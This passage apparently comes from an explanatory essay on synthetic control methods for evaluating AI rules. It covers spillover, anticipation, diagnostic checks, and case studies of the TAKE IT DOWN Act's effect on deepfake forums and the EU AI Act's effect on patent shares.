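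Telling the explanations apart takes other evidence. For Connecticut, Campbell suggested checking weather records and seat-belt sales, since a dry year or safer cars might also have reduced deaths. The equivalents for an AI rule would be the company's release history, traffic to rival products and the written definition of an incident. Campbell thought another explanation was a reason to reject a result only if it was plausible. This seems the right standard, because someone can always imagine an unrelated event that could explain the result.

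Spillover is especially awkward because it can bias the estimate in either direction. In Abadie's example of German reunification, Austria has a weight of 0.42 in synthetic West Germany. If reunification had lowered Austria's output by 100 dollars per person, the synthetic control would have fallen by 42 dollars, and West Germany's loss would have looked 42 dollars smaller. In the running example, harm moves to the donors, which makes the rule's effect look larger than it was.

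The error also depends on which donor is affected. If the 2 units of harm had all moved to donor A, the gap would have been −2 − 0.75 × 2 = −3.5. If they had all moved to donor B, it would have been −2 − 0.25 × 2 = −2.5, though the true effect is −2 in both cases. Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, warn that the calculation may give more weight to the donors that spillover affects most, since the connections that make two units move together can also carry the policy's effects between them. A chatbot's closest rival is a natural donor because the two are likely to move together, but users are also likely to switch to that rival when the chatbot becomes more restrictive.

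Even the direction of the bias from spillovers can be hard to settle, as two reanalyses of California's tobacco programme show. Cao and Dowd found evidence of spillovers in most years after the tax. Nevada, which had a large weight in the original study, seems to have had substantial spillovers early on. Cao and Dowd's estimate of the effect on California was smaller than the original in each of the first four years, which is consistent with Californians buying cigarettes across the border. Sakaguchi and Tagawa found instead that the tax reduced smoking in other states, which would make the original estimate too small.

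The two studies make different assumptions about spillovers. Cao and Dowd specify which states the tax might have affected and let the size and sign of each effect vary. In Sakaguchi and Tagawa's model, each state's smoking responds to smoking in the states connected to it, and one coefficient sets the strength of that response. If the coefficient is positive, a fall in California can only lower smoking elsewhere. The model then cannot represent Californians driving to Nevada to buy cigarettes, so its result is weak evidence against cross-border shopping.

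Removing the affected donors eliminates their spillover but may increase the unshared-shock term. When Di Stefano and Mellace dropped Austria, the typical error before reunification rose from about 119 dollars to 261. The estimated losses were on average about 42 percent larger than those from their own method, which keeps Austria and corrects for the spillover.

In *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models*, O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2024) try to detect affected donors from the data. They forecast each donor's first value after the policy using only earlier donor data, and drop donors whose actual values differ too much from the forecasts. They acknowledge that a wrong forecast could also mean that the wider environment changed, which a valid donor should reflect. So a jump in one donor's outcome is ambiguous in much the same way as the gap between the treated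 unit and its synthetic control.

### Responses before the start date

Anticipation is a response to a policy before its official date. It changes the periods the analyst uses to fit the weights, so its effect appears in the second term of the decomposition. Suppose the company in the running example begins complying early and records 13 in period 3 instead of 14. The best weights are now about 0.79 on donor A and 0.21 on donor B, which put the synthetic control for period 4 at 15.67 instead of 16. The estimated effect is −2.67, while the true effect is −3. The analyst also misses the reduction of 1 in period 3, because that period counts as pre-policy.

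Companies might instead rush out risky features before a ban. If that raised the period 3 figure to 15, the same calculation would give −3.33, and the rule would look more effective than it was.

Abadie recommends moving the start date back to before any response was likely. With a start after period 2, the weights return to 0.75 and 0.25, and the gaps are −1 in period 3 and −3 in period 4, both correct. Too early a date doesn't in itself bias the estimate, since the method lets the effect be zero in some periods and large in others. But it leaves fewer periods for fitting the weights, only two in this example, and with real, noisy data a fit to two periods would be worth very little.

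### Counts and rates

Harm can also fall because people use a system less. Suppose that without the rule, the treated unit would have had 8 million conversations in period 4 and 2 harmful incidents per million, or 16 incidents. With the rule, it has 6.5 million conversations at the same rate, or 13 incidents. The count is 3 lower only because the number of conversations, called the exposure, fell.

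Whether the fall in the count is an effect of the rule depends on why use fell. If a new age check put people off, the rule reduced incidents on this platform without making any conversation safer. If users left for a better product that would have appeared anyway, the fall is an unshared shock. Using rates instead of counts avoids treating this second fall as a reduction in harm, and also adjusts for the platforms' different sizes.

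Rates also pose a problem because they can change when the mix of users does. Take the two types of people from the earlier example, who average 14 and 22 in period 4 without the rule. The first type makes up three-quarters of the treated platform's users and the second type one-quarter, so the platform's average is 16 without the rule. Suppose the rule drives away all the second type, and they join donor B, where everyone already belongs to that type. The treated platform's average falls to 14. Donor B's average remains 22, so the synthetic control is still 16 and the gap is −2. That gap correctly measures the rule's effect on the platform's rate, but nobody has experienced less harm.

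### Choosing what to estimate

Shi and colleagues note that estimating different quantities requires different assumptions. For an AI rule, the analyst has to decide what the cause is and where to count the harm.

The effect being measured could be that of the rule alone, or of the rule together with everything companies do in response. Suppose a rule requires warning labels, and a company also closes its chatbot to teenagers, although the rule doesn't require it. The labels reduce harm by 1 and the closure reduces it by another 2. If the rule prompted the closure, the gap of −3 is the correct effect of the rule with the company's response, but a legislator who wants to know what the labels achieved needs the effect of the labels alone, which is −1.

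The synthetic control correctly estimates that harm without the rule would have been 16. But the legislator needs to know the harm with the labels and without the closure, which is 15. Nobody observed that outcome, and it can't be estimated from donors without the rule. Abadie's point that the treated outcome requires no assumptions applies only to the recorded outcome, which includes the effect of the closure. The analyst would need a company that added the labels and did nothing else, or a separate estimate of the closure's effect.

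The choice of where to count harm changes how the analyst should treat spillover. For harm on one platform, a rise on the donors is contamination to remove. For harm overall, it is part of the answer and counts at full size, whatever weights the donors have in the synthetic control. If the three platforms in the running example are equally large, the four histories give these answers:

| What happened | Change in harm on the platform | Change in harm overall | Change in the platform's recorded incidents |
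|---|---|---|---|
| The rule cut harm by 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| An unrelated event cut harm by 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The rule cut harm by 2 and moved 1 to each donor | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harm stayed at 16, but 3 cases ceased to be reportable | 0 | 0 | −3 |

All the figures are effects of the rule, assuming that the rule caused the change in reporting. When harm moves to the donors, the estimate of −3 differs from the rule's effect on the platform by 1 and from its effect on total harm by 3. A regulator who cares about total harm could treat the whole national market as one unit and use other countries as donors, so that shifts in harm between domestic platforms cancel out. This requires donor countries where the rule doesn't change what companies offer.

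The last column is for someone planning a regulator's caseload, who would count a change in the definition of an incident as a real effect. Few people asking whether a rule worked want to know about the caseload, but it is often the only outcome with data. Seidman and Couzens, in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, similarly complain that police statistics measure crime inadequately and are influenced by being watched. They quote Campbell's warning that once officials use a statistic publicly to judge performance, political motives will change how people keep the records.

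## What can checks on the fit show, and what can they not?

An analyst who finds a gap usually reruns the calculation in several ways before attributing the gap to the policy. Some of these reruns are good at exposing a synthetic control that never worked. It is much harder to tell whether a previously reliable control stopped working when the policy began, because from then on the treated unit's recorded outcome may include the policy's effect.

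### Holding out the last periods before the policy

One check is to fit the weights without the last few periods before the policy, then see how well they predict those periods. In the running example, periods 1 and 2 alone give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. These weights predict 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 20 = 14 for period 3, which matches the treated unit's recorded value.

A hold-out mainly detects matches that arose by chance. In the earlier case, where every unit goes up or down at random, a donor that has matched the treated unit for four periods has only a 1 in 16 chance of matching it for the next four, so holding out four periods would expose most false matches.

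The fit itself gives much less warning of poor later predictions, as the simulations by Shi and colleagues described earlier show. They sampled 2,000 people from each group in every period, fitted the weights to three-quarters of the periods and predicted the rest. Adding badly chosen variables improved the fit as much as adding well-chosen ones, but made the later predictions much worse. With the well-chosen variables, the average squared error in the later periods was 0.13 instead of 0.24. Shi and colleagues conclude that the observed data alone can't show whether the estimate is valid.

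They use "observed data" to mean the fitting periods. Each group's mix of people stayed constant in these simulations, so a hold-out would have revealed the problem. They also fitted the weights by ordinary regression without the usual limits, which makes overfitting easier. But their conclusion still holds when the fit predicts the held-out periods well, because a factor that was zero before the policy doesn't affect those periods either.

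The hold-out has several formal versions. In *Incentive-Aware Synthetic Control* (2023), the analyst uses the donors to learn how outcomes in the first half of the pre-policy period predict the average outcome in the second half, then applies this relationship to the treated unit. A large error suggests that the donors can't represent that unit. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (2026) predicts each of the last few pre-policy dates (for California, the four years before 1989) from the history before it, and compares the treated unit's errors with those of held-out donors. The paper recommends choosing the dates in advance and keeping them few, so that enough history remains before the first one. It also warns that the method's conditions may hold before the policy and fail afterwards.

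Each date in such a check is a separate test. With four independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent, so one failed test out of four isn't strong evidence against the synthetic control.

Held-out periods also give a more accurate measure of uncertainty. Weights partly fit the noise in the periods used to choose them, so the errors in those periods are too small. In simulations in *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit*, 95 percent intervals based on such errors contained the true effect only 82 percent of the time, even though the treated unit's growth came from the same distribution as the donors'. The paper instead fits the weights on an early block of periods and measures the error on a later one. The analyst still has to assume a limit on how sharply the trend in the gap between the treated unit and its synthetic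 control would have changed without the policy.

### Pretending the policy came earlier

Backdating, also called an in-time placebo test, uses nearly the same arithmetic. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) describes it as setting a false, earlier policy date and checking whether the outcomes diverge before the real one.

Rerunning the fit with an earlier start date can catch anticipation. In the earlier example, a company began complying early, and a start date after period 2 revealed a gap of −1 in period 3. But a gap like that could also come from noise or from donors that never matched the treated unit properly, and moving the date wouldn't fix a bad donor pool. The company's release history would help more than another rerun in identifying the cause.

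Passing a test on pre-policy data is weaker evidence than it sounds, especially when the series is short. *A Synthetic Control Approach to Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects* (2026) treats each pre-policy period in turn as if it came after the policy, using weights estimated from the periods before it. Its application has only three pre-policy periods, and the test finds no violation of parallel trends. The paper calls this direct evidence of parallel trends, which seems too strong to me because a test with so little data can detect only large violations.

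Researchers may also be tempted to drop the years that a synthetic control fits badly. Pickett and colleagues point to two studies that left out some pre-policy years to improve the fit. They suggest treating this as a failed placebo test, since the synthetic control couldn't reproduce all the available years. Reporting only the analyses that pass a check causes a subtler problem, because some pass only when noise hides a real mismatch. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* cites Roth's (2022) finding that testing for parallel trends first distorts later inference.

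### Dropping donors and changing predictors

The leave-one-out check tests how much the estimate depends on any one donor. The analyst drops each weighted donor in turn, fits new weights and recalculates the gap. Suppose the pool contains A, B and the earlier donor C, which matched A until the policy and then recorded 18. Dropping C gives a gap of −3 and dropping A gives −6, and the pre-policy fit is perfect in both cases. The analyst can't tell from the pre-policy data which gap is right, but now knows to find out what happened to A and C.

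A change in the weights is not in itself a problem, because very different weights can give similar predictions when donors are correlated (*Graph-regularized synthetic control for spatial panels with post-only treated locations*, 2026). The analyst needs to check whether the gap moves and, if it does, whether the fit has worsened. Dropping a good donor can shift the gap by making the synthetic control worse, as may happen when Austria is removed from West Germany's donors.

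Dropping one donor at a time works badly when several share a fault. In the California example from Ding and Toulis, all nine altered unemployment series fell by 90 after the policy. If the analyst dropped the one that received weight, any of the other eight could take its place. The same could happen with AI companies if a new rule led all of a company's rivals to change their products. The analyst would need to drop the whole group, and might then have no donors left.

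Changing the predictors can move the estimate for reasons unrelated to the policy. Pickett and colleagues showed this with simulated states described by their shares of different racial groups, education levels and industries. The shares in each set add up to one, so analysts usually leave one category out. Which one they omit doesn't affect the predictions of an ordinary regression, but in synthetic control it can change how much every other predictor counts, and therefore the weights.

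There were 60 ways to leave out one category from each set. When the states were alike, the standard deviation of the estimates across these versions was just over 5 percent of the outcome's standard deviation. When the states had lasting differences, it was as high as 35 percent with R's default method and 55 percent with Stata's.

The fit is not a reliable way to choose among versions either. Pickett and colleagues ranked nine methods by how closely they fitted the pre-policy data. For the best-fitting method, the most common result was the smallest bias of the nine, but the third most common was the largest. The second-best-fitting method had the smallest bias more often than the best-fitting one did.

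If the estimate barely changes when reasonable alternative donors and predictors are used, it doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice, but the versions may still share an error. Spruk explains why adding oil dependence as a predictor may not solve the problem with Iran. Software that weights each predictor by how much it improves the pre-policy fit will tend to give oil dependence little weight, because it hardly affected the fit before 2012. If a shock hits only the treated unit, every version of the synthetic control will miss it.

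### Do the donors keep to their earlier patterns?

The checks so far use either the period before the policy or different versions of the same estimate. Another is to examine what the donors did afterwards. If they start moving in combinations that never occurred before the policy, the earlier data can't show how to weight them.

Donors A, B and C illustrate this. Before the policy, their outcomes in that order were (8, 16, 8) in period 1, (10, 18, 10) in period 2 and (12, 20, 12) in period 3. A equals C in all three lists, and in any list made by scaling them and adding them together. These lists form a subspace. An outcome of (14, 22, 14) in period 4 would lie inside it, but the actual outcome, (14, 22, 18), lies outside because A and C differ.

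*Synthetic Interventions* (2020), a working paper that Agarwal, Shah and Shen (2025) later published in *Operations Research*, turns this idea into a subspace inclusion test. The analyst uses a singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of donor outcomes into separate patterns ranked by size, and keeps the largest ones. Doing this for the periods before and after the policy gives two sets of patterns, $V_{\text{pre}}$ and $V_{\text{post}}$. The test statistic is

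$$\hat\tau=\big\|(I-V_{\text{pre}}V_{\text{pre}}')\,V_{\text{post}}\big\|_F^2 .$$

The bracket removes the part of the later patterns that lies inside the earlier subspace, and $\hat\tau$ adds up the squares of what remains. $\hat\tau$ is zero if the later patterns lie entirely inside that subspace, and its maximum is the number of later patterns. Agarwal and colleagues use a rule of thumb that rejects stability if $\hat\tau$ exceeds 5 percent of that maximum.

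Such a rule can miss an important change. In the three-donor example, the part of (14, 22, 18) outside the subspace accounts for 0.8 percent of the vector's squared length (8 of 1,004). The donors would easily pass, although moving the weight from A to C doubles the estimated effect. Agarwal and colleagues also derive a stricter threshold that depends on the amount of noise. The example has no noise, so this threshold would be zero and the donors would fail.

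The statistic was 0.01 for the Basque Country, below the threshold of 0.05, so the donors passed. It was 1.64 for California, above the threshold of 0.15, which means roughly half of the later pattern lay outside the earlier subspace. Agarwal and colleagues say this may cast doubt on any linear prediction for California, including the original synthetic control.

The California result deserves some caution. The working paper lists 29 years before the policy and 12 after, but the series has only 31. The 29 is probably a misprint for 19, though someone should rerun the test to make sure. The test also covers all 38 donor states, while synthetic California uses only five. A new pattern causes no bias if it affects the treated unit and its synthetic control equally. So a failed test is a reason to investigate the donors, but doesn't by itself show that the estimate is wrong.

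A more basic limitation is that a pass can't rule out a change that affects only the treated unit, because both sets of patterns come from the donors and the formula doesn't include the treated unit's outcomes. Suppose an unrelated outage at the treated company reduces harm by 3 in period 4. Donors A and B still record 14 and 22, so $\hat\tau$ doesn't change. Adding the treated company's later outcomes wouldn't fix this, because they may include the policy's effect.

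Spruk's diagnostic for silent factors has the same limitation but can give a clearer warning about a shock that the analyst has measured. It compares the shock with the common factors estimated from the donors. For Iran, these factors explained 92 percent of the variation in the oil price before 2012. In 2016–17, the unexplained part was on average 7.7 times its typical size before 2012, and Spruk regards anything well above 2 as a warning sign. Analysts can calculate this ratio before they see any results for the treated unit, but they have to know which shock to look for.

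One check listed in *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* does use the treated unit's later data. The analyst repeats the analysis on a placebo outcome, meaning one that the policy shouldn't affect. For a rule about dangerous medical advice, that might be complaints about billing. If the company's outage reduced both outcomes, a gap would probably appear in the billing complaints too. I think this is the most useful check for a shock confined to one company, but only if the two outcomes respond to the same shocks. Billing complaints wouldn't reveal a change in how the company records medical incidents, for example.

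### What a low placebo p-value means

The p-value from the placebo test across donors is a true probability only if, when the policy has no effect, the treated unit's errors are exchangeable with the donors'. Roughly, each unit must be equally likely to have the largest ratio of error after the policy to error before it.

Dividing by the earlier error adjusts for donors that always fit badly, but it doesn't help if the treated unit becomes less predictable later. Suppose there are 20 units with normally distributed errors and one period after the policy, and the policy has no effect. If the treated unit's later error is typically twice as large as the others', it will rank first about 30 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. A company that is growing quickly or changing its products more often than its rivals could easily become less predictable in this way.

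A mismatch in loadings also breaks exchangeability. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* says that exchangeability requires stronger assumptions for synthetic control than for difference-in-differences with parallel trends, because synthetic control doesn't exactly reproduce the treated unit's loadings. When a factor moves, the mismatch produces a unit-specific error that can last for years. Spruk notes that placebo results for other countries would not reveal Iran's particular exposure to oil.

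A low p-value shows that the treated unit diverged from its synthetic control by an unusual amount, but not why. The four histories that could explain the gap of −3 in the running example all produce the same recorded figures, and therefore the same p-value. Adding more donors can make the p-value smaller without making any of the four less likely.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the answer

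An analyst can try many combinations of donors, predictors and dates until one gives a preferred result. Researchers call this specification searching, and Pickett and colleagues cite work on it by Ferman and colleagues (2020). If the policy had no effect and ten specifications gave independent results, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one was significant at the 5 percent level. Specifications that use the same data are usually correlated, which lowers that chance, but an analyst may try many more than ten.

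Researchers can search for a good fit without meaning to mislead. Pickett and colleagues list studies that chose donors or predictors because they gave the best pre-policy fit, which probably seemed like a neutral rule to the researchers. Ding and Toulis worry more about cherry-picked donors. They propose screening out any donor whose past movements help little in reconstructing the treated unit's, and vice versa. In their simulations, this reduced the bias from cherry-picking.

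A better protection is to write down the outcome, donor pool, predictors, policy date and number of held-out periods before seeing the later data. If a law passes months before it applies, the analyst can publish this plan before most of the relevant outcomes exist. Matching on every pre-policy outcome and no other predictors also leaves the analyst fewer choices, and Pickett and colleagues suggest reporting that version alongside the main analysis.

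Sometimes the analyst has to depart from the plan, for example after learning that a donor adopted the same rule. Reporting the estimate with and without that donor lets readers judge the change. But fixing the plan in advance only prevents the analyst from choosing it for the estimate it gives. Even if the plan was published years ahead, its weights can stop giving a good estimate of what would have happened without the policy once the policy starts.

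### Augmented synthetic control and synthetic difference-in-differences

Two popular modifications are sometimes useful when no weighted average of donors fits well. Ben-Michael and colleagues introduced augmented synthetic control in 2021. It starts with the usual estimate and adds a correction from a regression fitted to the donors:

$$\hat Y^N_{1t}=\sum_j w_jY_{jt}+\Big(\hat m_{1t}-\sum_j w_j\hat m_{jt}\Big).$$

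Here $\hat m_{jt}$ is the regression's prediction for unit $j$ in period $t$, based on that unit's outcomes before the policy. If the synthetic control exactly matches the treated unit's outcomes before the policy, a linear regression gives a correction of zero.

Take the earlier treated unit that recorded 22, 24 and 26, for which the best synthetic control was B alone, 6 too low in every period. Both donors rose by 2 between periods 3 and 4, so the regression predicts 28 for the treated unit and 22 for B. The correction is 6, and the corrected estimate of the untreated outcome is 28. (The actual method shrinks the correction somewhat to avoid overfitting.)

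Synthetic difference-in-differences (Arkhangelsky et al., 2021) weights earlier periods as well as donors. It chooses the period weights so that the donors' earlier outcomes predict their later ones, then subtracts the weighted average of the earlier gaps from the later gap. In this example, every earlier gap is 6, so the estimated untreated outcome is again 28. If the treated unit's outcome after the policy is 25, ordinary synthetic control gives an effect of +3, while both modified methods give −3.

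The modifications correct for imperfect fit, which can matter a lot. In simulations by Pickett and colleagues, augmented synthetic control usually had smaller errors than the standard versions when the methods differed clearly. But those simulations included no sudden break in the untreated outcome at the policy date. The time weights in synthetic difference-in-differences can reduce bias from factors that change over time if the donors' earlier outcomes help predict their later ones and the same relationship holds for the treated unit.

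Spruk argues that neither augmented synthetic control nor synthetic difference-in-differences deals with a silent factor. The first corrects mismatches in pre-policy outcomes, where such a factor leaves almost no trace. The second keeps the usual limits on the donors' weights, so it can't match a country that depends more on oil than any donor does. To relax weight stability itself, an analyst has to let the weights change after the policy and assume how far they could have moved, as Koo and Guo do.

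In the example with the outcome of 25, suppose the policy did nothing and a new shock to the treated unit alone lowered its outcome from 28 to 25. The donors' figures are unchanged, so both modified methods still predict 28 and estimate an effect of −3.

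## Can the effect of an AI rule be separated from anticipation and other events?

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or made with AI. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known websites for fake pornography of real people, shut down. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) used synthetic controls to estimate how these events affected three other sites where people share or request such images. Posting mostly went up. It is hard to tell whether the law contributed, because the increase on one site began before the vote and another site had only just come back online.

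### Three forums after the vote

The President had already said he would sign the bill, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro took the House vote as the point when the law became almost certain. They treated the vote and the shutdown of MrDeepfakes as one "compound intervention". The site said a critical service provider had permanently cut it off, but nobody had confirmed that the provider acted because of the bill.

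The data cover 48 weeks from November 2024 to September 2025, 25 before the vote and 23 after. The sites are the anonymous forum 4chan and two pornography forums, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. The treated units are the subforums most likely to contain fake images, and the donors are other pornographic subforums on the same site. For Websites A and B, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months.

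| Treated unit | Average weekly gap | Placebo rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI: posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI: new contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": new contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
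| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests": posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

On Website A, the gap adds up to about 17,000 extra posts over 23 weeks, in a subforum that had about 75,000 posts over the whole study. Both null results come from Website B. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro left out the contributor counts for those two categories because the synthetic controls fitted them badly before the vote.

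They mark the 4chan result as significant even though its p-value is 0.100, reasoning that ten units do not allow a smaller one. This is a weak standard, because if the law had no effect and all ten boards were equally likely to rank first, the requests board would still rank first one time in ten.

4chan also had an outage from 14 April until 25 April, three days before the vote. Using donors from the same site helps, because an outage that stops every board cancels out if the boards recover at the same speed. But people asking for images may return at a different rate from people posting them. The requests board ran below its synthetic control before the outage and overtook it after the vote. A backlog of requests could explain a surge of a few weeks, but not one that lasted until September. A lasting change in who came back to the site could explain both. The outage also makes the fit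 look slightly better than it is, since any set of weights fits perfectly in a week when every board records zero posts.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts from the board and classed 86.1 percent as requests for fake sexual images. The sample spans the whole study period, so it can't show that the extra posts after the vote were such requests.

### An increase that began six weeks early

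Website A has the clearest rules about what belongs in its fakes subforum, so its figures are probably the best measure of the three. They also have the worst timing problem. The subforum's figures were below those of its synthetic control in November and December, began to pull away in mid-March, and were visibly higher by mid-April, before the House had voted.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore repeated the analysis with a start date of 16 March, the deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act for websites to assess the risk that their users would encounter illegal content. The average gap barely changed, going from 737.1 to 762.7 for posts and from 111.2 to 102.7 for contributors. But the ratio of squared error after the policy to squared error before it rose about eightfold. For posts it was 79.1 with the April date and 634.9 with the March one, and for contributors it was 25.8 and then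 201.7. Most of the original pre-policy error must have come from the six weeks that the new start date moved into the post-policy period.

Something seems to have changed around mid-March, because a slow drift wouldn't produce this pattern. If the subforum had diverged from its donors by the same amount every week since November, and the fit had averaged over that drift, the ratio would have been about 12 with the April date and 22 with the March date.

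It is unclear what caused the change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say that moving the date can't distinguish anticipation of the American law from a response to the British deadline. Anticipation is possible, since the Senate had passed the bill in February. But MrDeepfakes was still open in March, so its users had little reason to leave yet, and fear of prosecution would more likely lead people to post less. The cause could also be a new image generator or a change in how Website A ran the subforum.

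They nonetheless describe the main effect as robust, because the gap after the vote persists with either start date. That doesn't follow, because if something in March had permanently raised posting by 750 a week, the gap after the vote would still average about 750 even if the vote had done nothing. The vote can only have caused whatever further increase came after 28 April. To look for one, an analyst could fit the weights to data up to mid-March, then compare the gap in the weeks just before the vote with the gap in the weeks after it. Even then, a March change whose effect was still growing would look like an effect of the vote.

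### Donors from the same website

Taking donors from the same site helps because holidays, outages, changes in the site's popularity and new site-wide rules affect all the subforums. Many of the shocks that would ruin a comparison between websites therefore mostly cancel out.

But the law may also have affected the donors. It covers both fakes and real images published without consent, and the latter are likely to appear in some of Website B's donor categories, such as "Amateur", "Homemade" and "Voyeur". If the law led people to post less in these categories, the synthetic control would fall and the fakes would appear to have increased. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro assume that the law mainly affects the treated subforums, which seems reasonable for fully consensual genres but less so for these categories.

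Website B also lets users give a post several tags, so an AI-generated picture can count towards both the treated unit and a donor. This would make the estimated increase too small. It's difficult to know which of these two biases is larger.

A more serious problem is that the donors contain much less AI-generated material. Image generators were getting better and cheaper throughout this period, which would have increased posting in the AI categories with or without a new law. In the factor model, the treated subforums have a high loading on progress in image generation, while most donors have one near zero. The weights would not account for any acceleration in that progress after they were fitted. Website B had also introduced its "AI-generated" tag only recently, so some of the increase there may come from users getting used to it.

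Relabelling could also matter. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say they can't rule out that users dropped the "Celebrities" and "Fakes" tags to attract less attention. The estimated fall in "Celebrities" is more than half the size of the rise in "AI-generated", which would fit this explanation. But the tags overlap, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

A better donor would be a category that depends on the same AI tools but has no real victim, such as AI-generated pictures of cartoon characters. A new image generator would affect this category too, but the law would largely not cover it. Some of the 4chan boards used as donors, which carry adult cartoons, may already come close.

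### Deterrence, displacement or both

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity between platforms and did not suppress it, and that users seem to have been aware of the law but not deterred by it. But a gap on one of the receiving sites is a net figure. Website A's gain of 737 posts a week could mean that the shutdown brought in 737 from elsewhere and the law deterred none, or that the shutdown brought in 1,037 and the law deterred 300.

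People leaving MrDeepfakes seem unlikely to account for most of the increase on Website A, let alone the increase on 4chan as well. Over about seven years, MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts, or some 134 a week, from 1,880 contributors. Website A alone gained more than five times as many posts a week. Its gap in newly active contributors adds up to about 2,560 over the 23 weeks, more than the total number of contributors MrDeepfakes ever had. The comparison is rough because MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, people who had only watched may have started posting, and someone who stopped for two months and came back would count as newly active again. Even so, growth is a likelier explanation for most of the increase, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report net growth alongside displacement.

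Some displacement probably happened. MrDeepfakes itself had opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite research on two US laws against sex trafficking passed in 2018. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed after the laws passed, and within months advertising had increased significantly on sites outside US jurisdiction.

Measuring deterrence would require users affected by only one of the two events. Former MrDeepfakes users outside the United States, for example, lost the site but had less to fear from American prosecutors. If their posting rose more than Americans' did, that would suggest the law had deterred some people. This comparison would be hard to make because none of the three forums publishes its users' locations.

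### The removal duty began after the data ended

The law's two main parts have start dates a year apart. The criminal ban applied as soon as the President signed the law on 19 May 2025, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder* to adult websites. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing images. The forum data end in September 2025, almost eight months before that deadline. No part of the law was in force for the first three weeks after the vote.

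So the estimates are about an expected law and then a criminal ban, not the removal duty. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report no evidence that any of the three sites was taking images down, but the law didn't yet require them to.

The duty itself is backed by stronger enforcement. According to *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, platforms must remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request or face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. The FTC also opened a website for complaints, and Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter into Effect* reports that the agency sent warning letters.

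Any effect should differ across the three forums. Website B already appears to act on removal requests. Website A offers no way to make one and appears from its hosting records to be hosted in Belize. On 4chan, most posts disappear within days, often before a request could take effect. An average over all three would hide these differences, so it would be better to predict the effect on each site beforehand and test each prediction separately.

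Other events soon followed. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported the seizures in mid-June, less than four weeks after the removal duty began. By the end of July, Minnesota had a new law against "nudification" tools and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block it (Masnick, 2026, *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*). Weekly data would let an analyst examine the short period before the seizures separately, whereas an average for the whole summer would combine the effect of the removal duty with everything else.

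### Patents and the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed in April 2021 and adopted in 2024, sets stricter requirements for AI systems that pose more risk. Many politicians and technology executives say that such rules drive innovation out of Europe. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) tests this claim using applications to the European Patent Office. It compares the AI Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, and the European Green Deal, a climate programme announced in 2019.

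Each policy has its own synthetic EU, built from a pool of 11 donors: the United States, Japan, South Korea, China, Switzerland, Israel, Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom, Norway and Taiwan. The outcome is the EU's patent share in the technology the policy covers.

| Policy and start date | Donor weights | Typical error before | Estimated effect | Placebo rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
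| GDPR, 2018 | US 0.70, Japan 0.30 | 0.030 | −4.6 points | 3 of 12 | 0.250 |
| Green Deal, 2019 | US 1.00 | 0.122 | +12.4 points | 9 of 12 | 0.750 |
| AI Act, 2021 | US 0.50, UK 0.22, South Korea 0.19, Switzerland 0.10 | 0.050 | +3.8 points | 7 of 12 | 0.583 |

With 12 units the smallest possible p-value is 0.083, so none of these estimates could have been significant at the 5 percent level.

The Green Deal estimate is the easiest to dismiss, and Tomić and Dragičević do so themselves. The EU was already so far ahead in green technology that no average of donors could match it, and the calculation put all the weight on the United States. If the error of 0.122 is a fraction, it means 12.2 percentage points, almost exactly the size of the estimated effect, so the EU was about as far ahead after 2019 as before.

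The same reading undermines the AI Act estimate, because an error of 0.050 would mean that the synthetic EU typically missed the real one by 5 points before the proposal, more than the estimated effect of 3.8 points. Tomić and Dragičević call this a good fit, but it is good only compared with the fit for the Green Deal.

The data also include only one year after the proposal, 2021. The European Commission published the proposal in April, nearly a third of the way through that year, and a patent application filed in the autumn would usually protect work begun some time earlier. Even a precise estimate could hardly show how the AI Act affected research, and it couldn't show anything about obligations that started to apply four years later. Tomić and Dragičević accept that one year of data rules out strong claims.

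Their claim that the EU outperformed the United States in AI relies on a simpler comparison. Core AI patents from the EU in 2021 were 97.9 percent above their 2016–20 average, compared with 78.6 percent for the United States and 102.3 percent for the rest of the world. Europe roughly kept pace with an AI boom, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that regulation kills innovation but doesn't show that the proposal helped.

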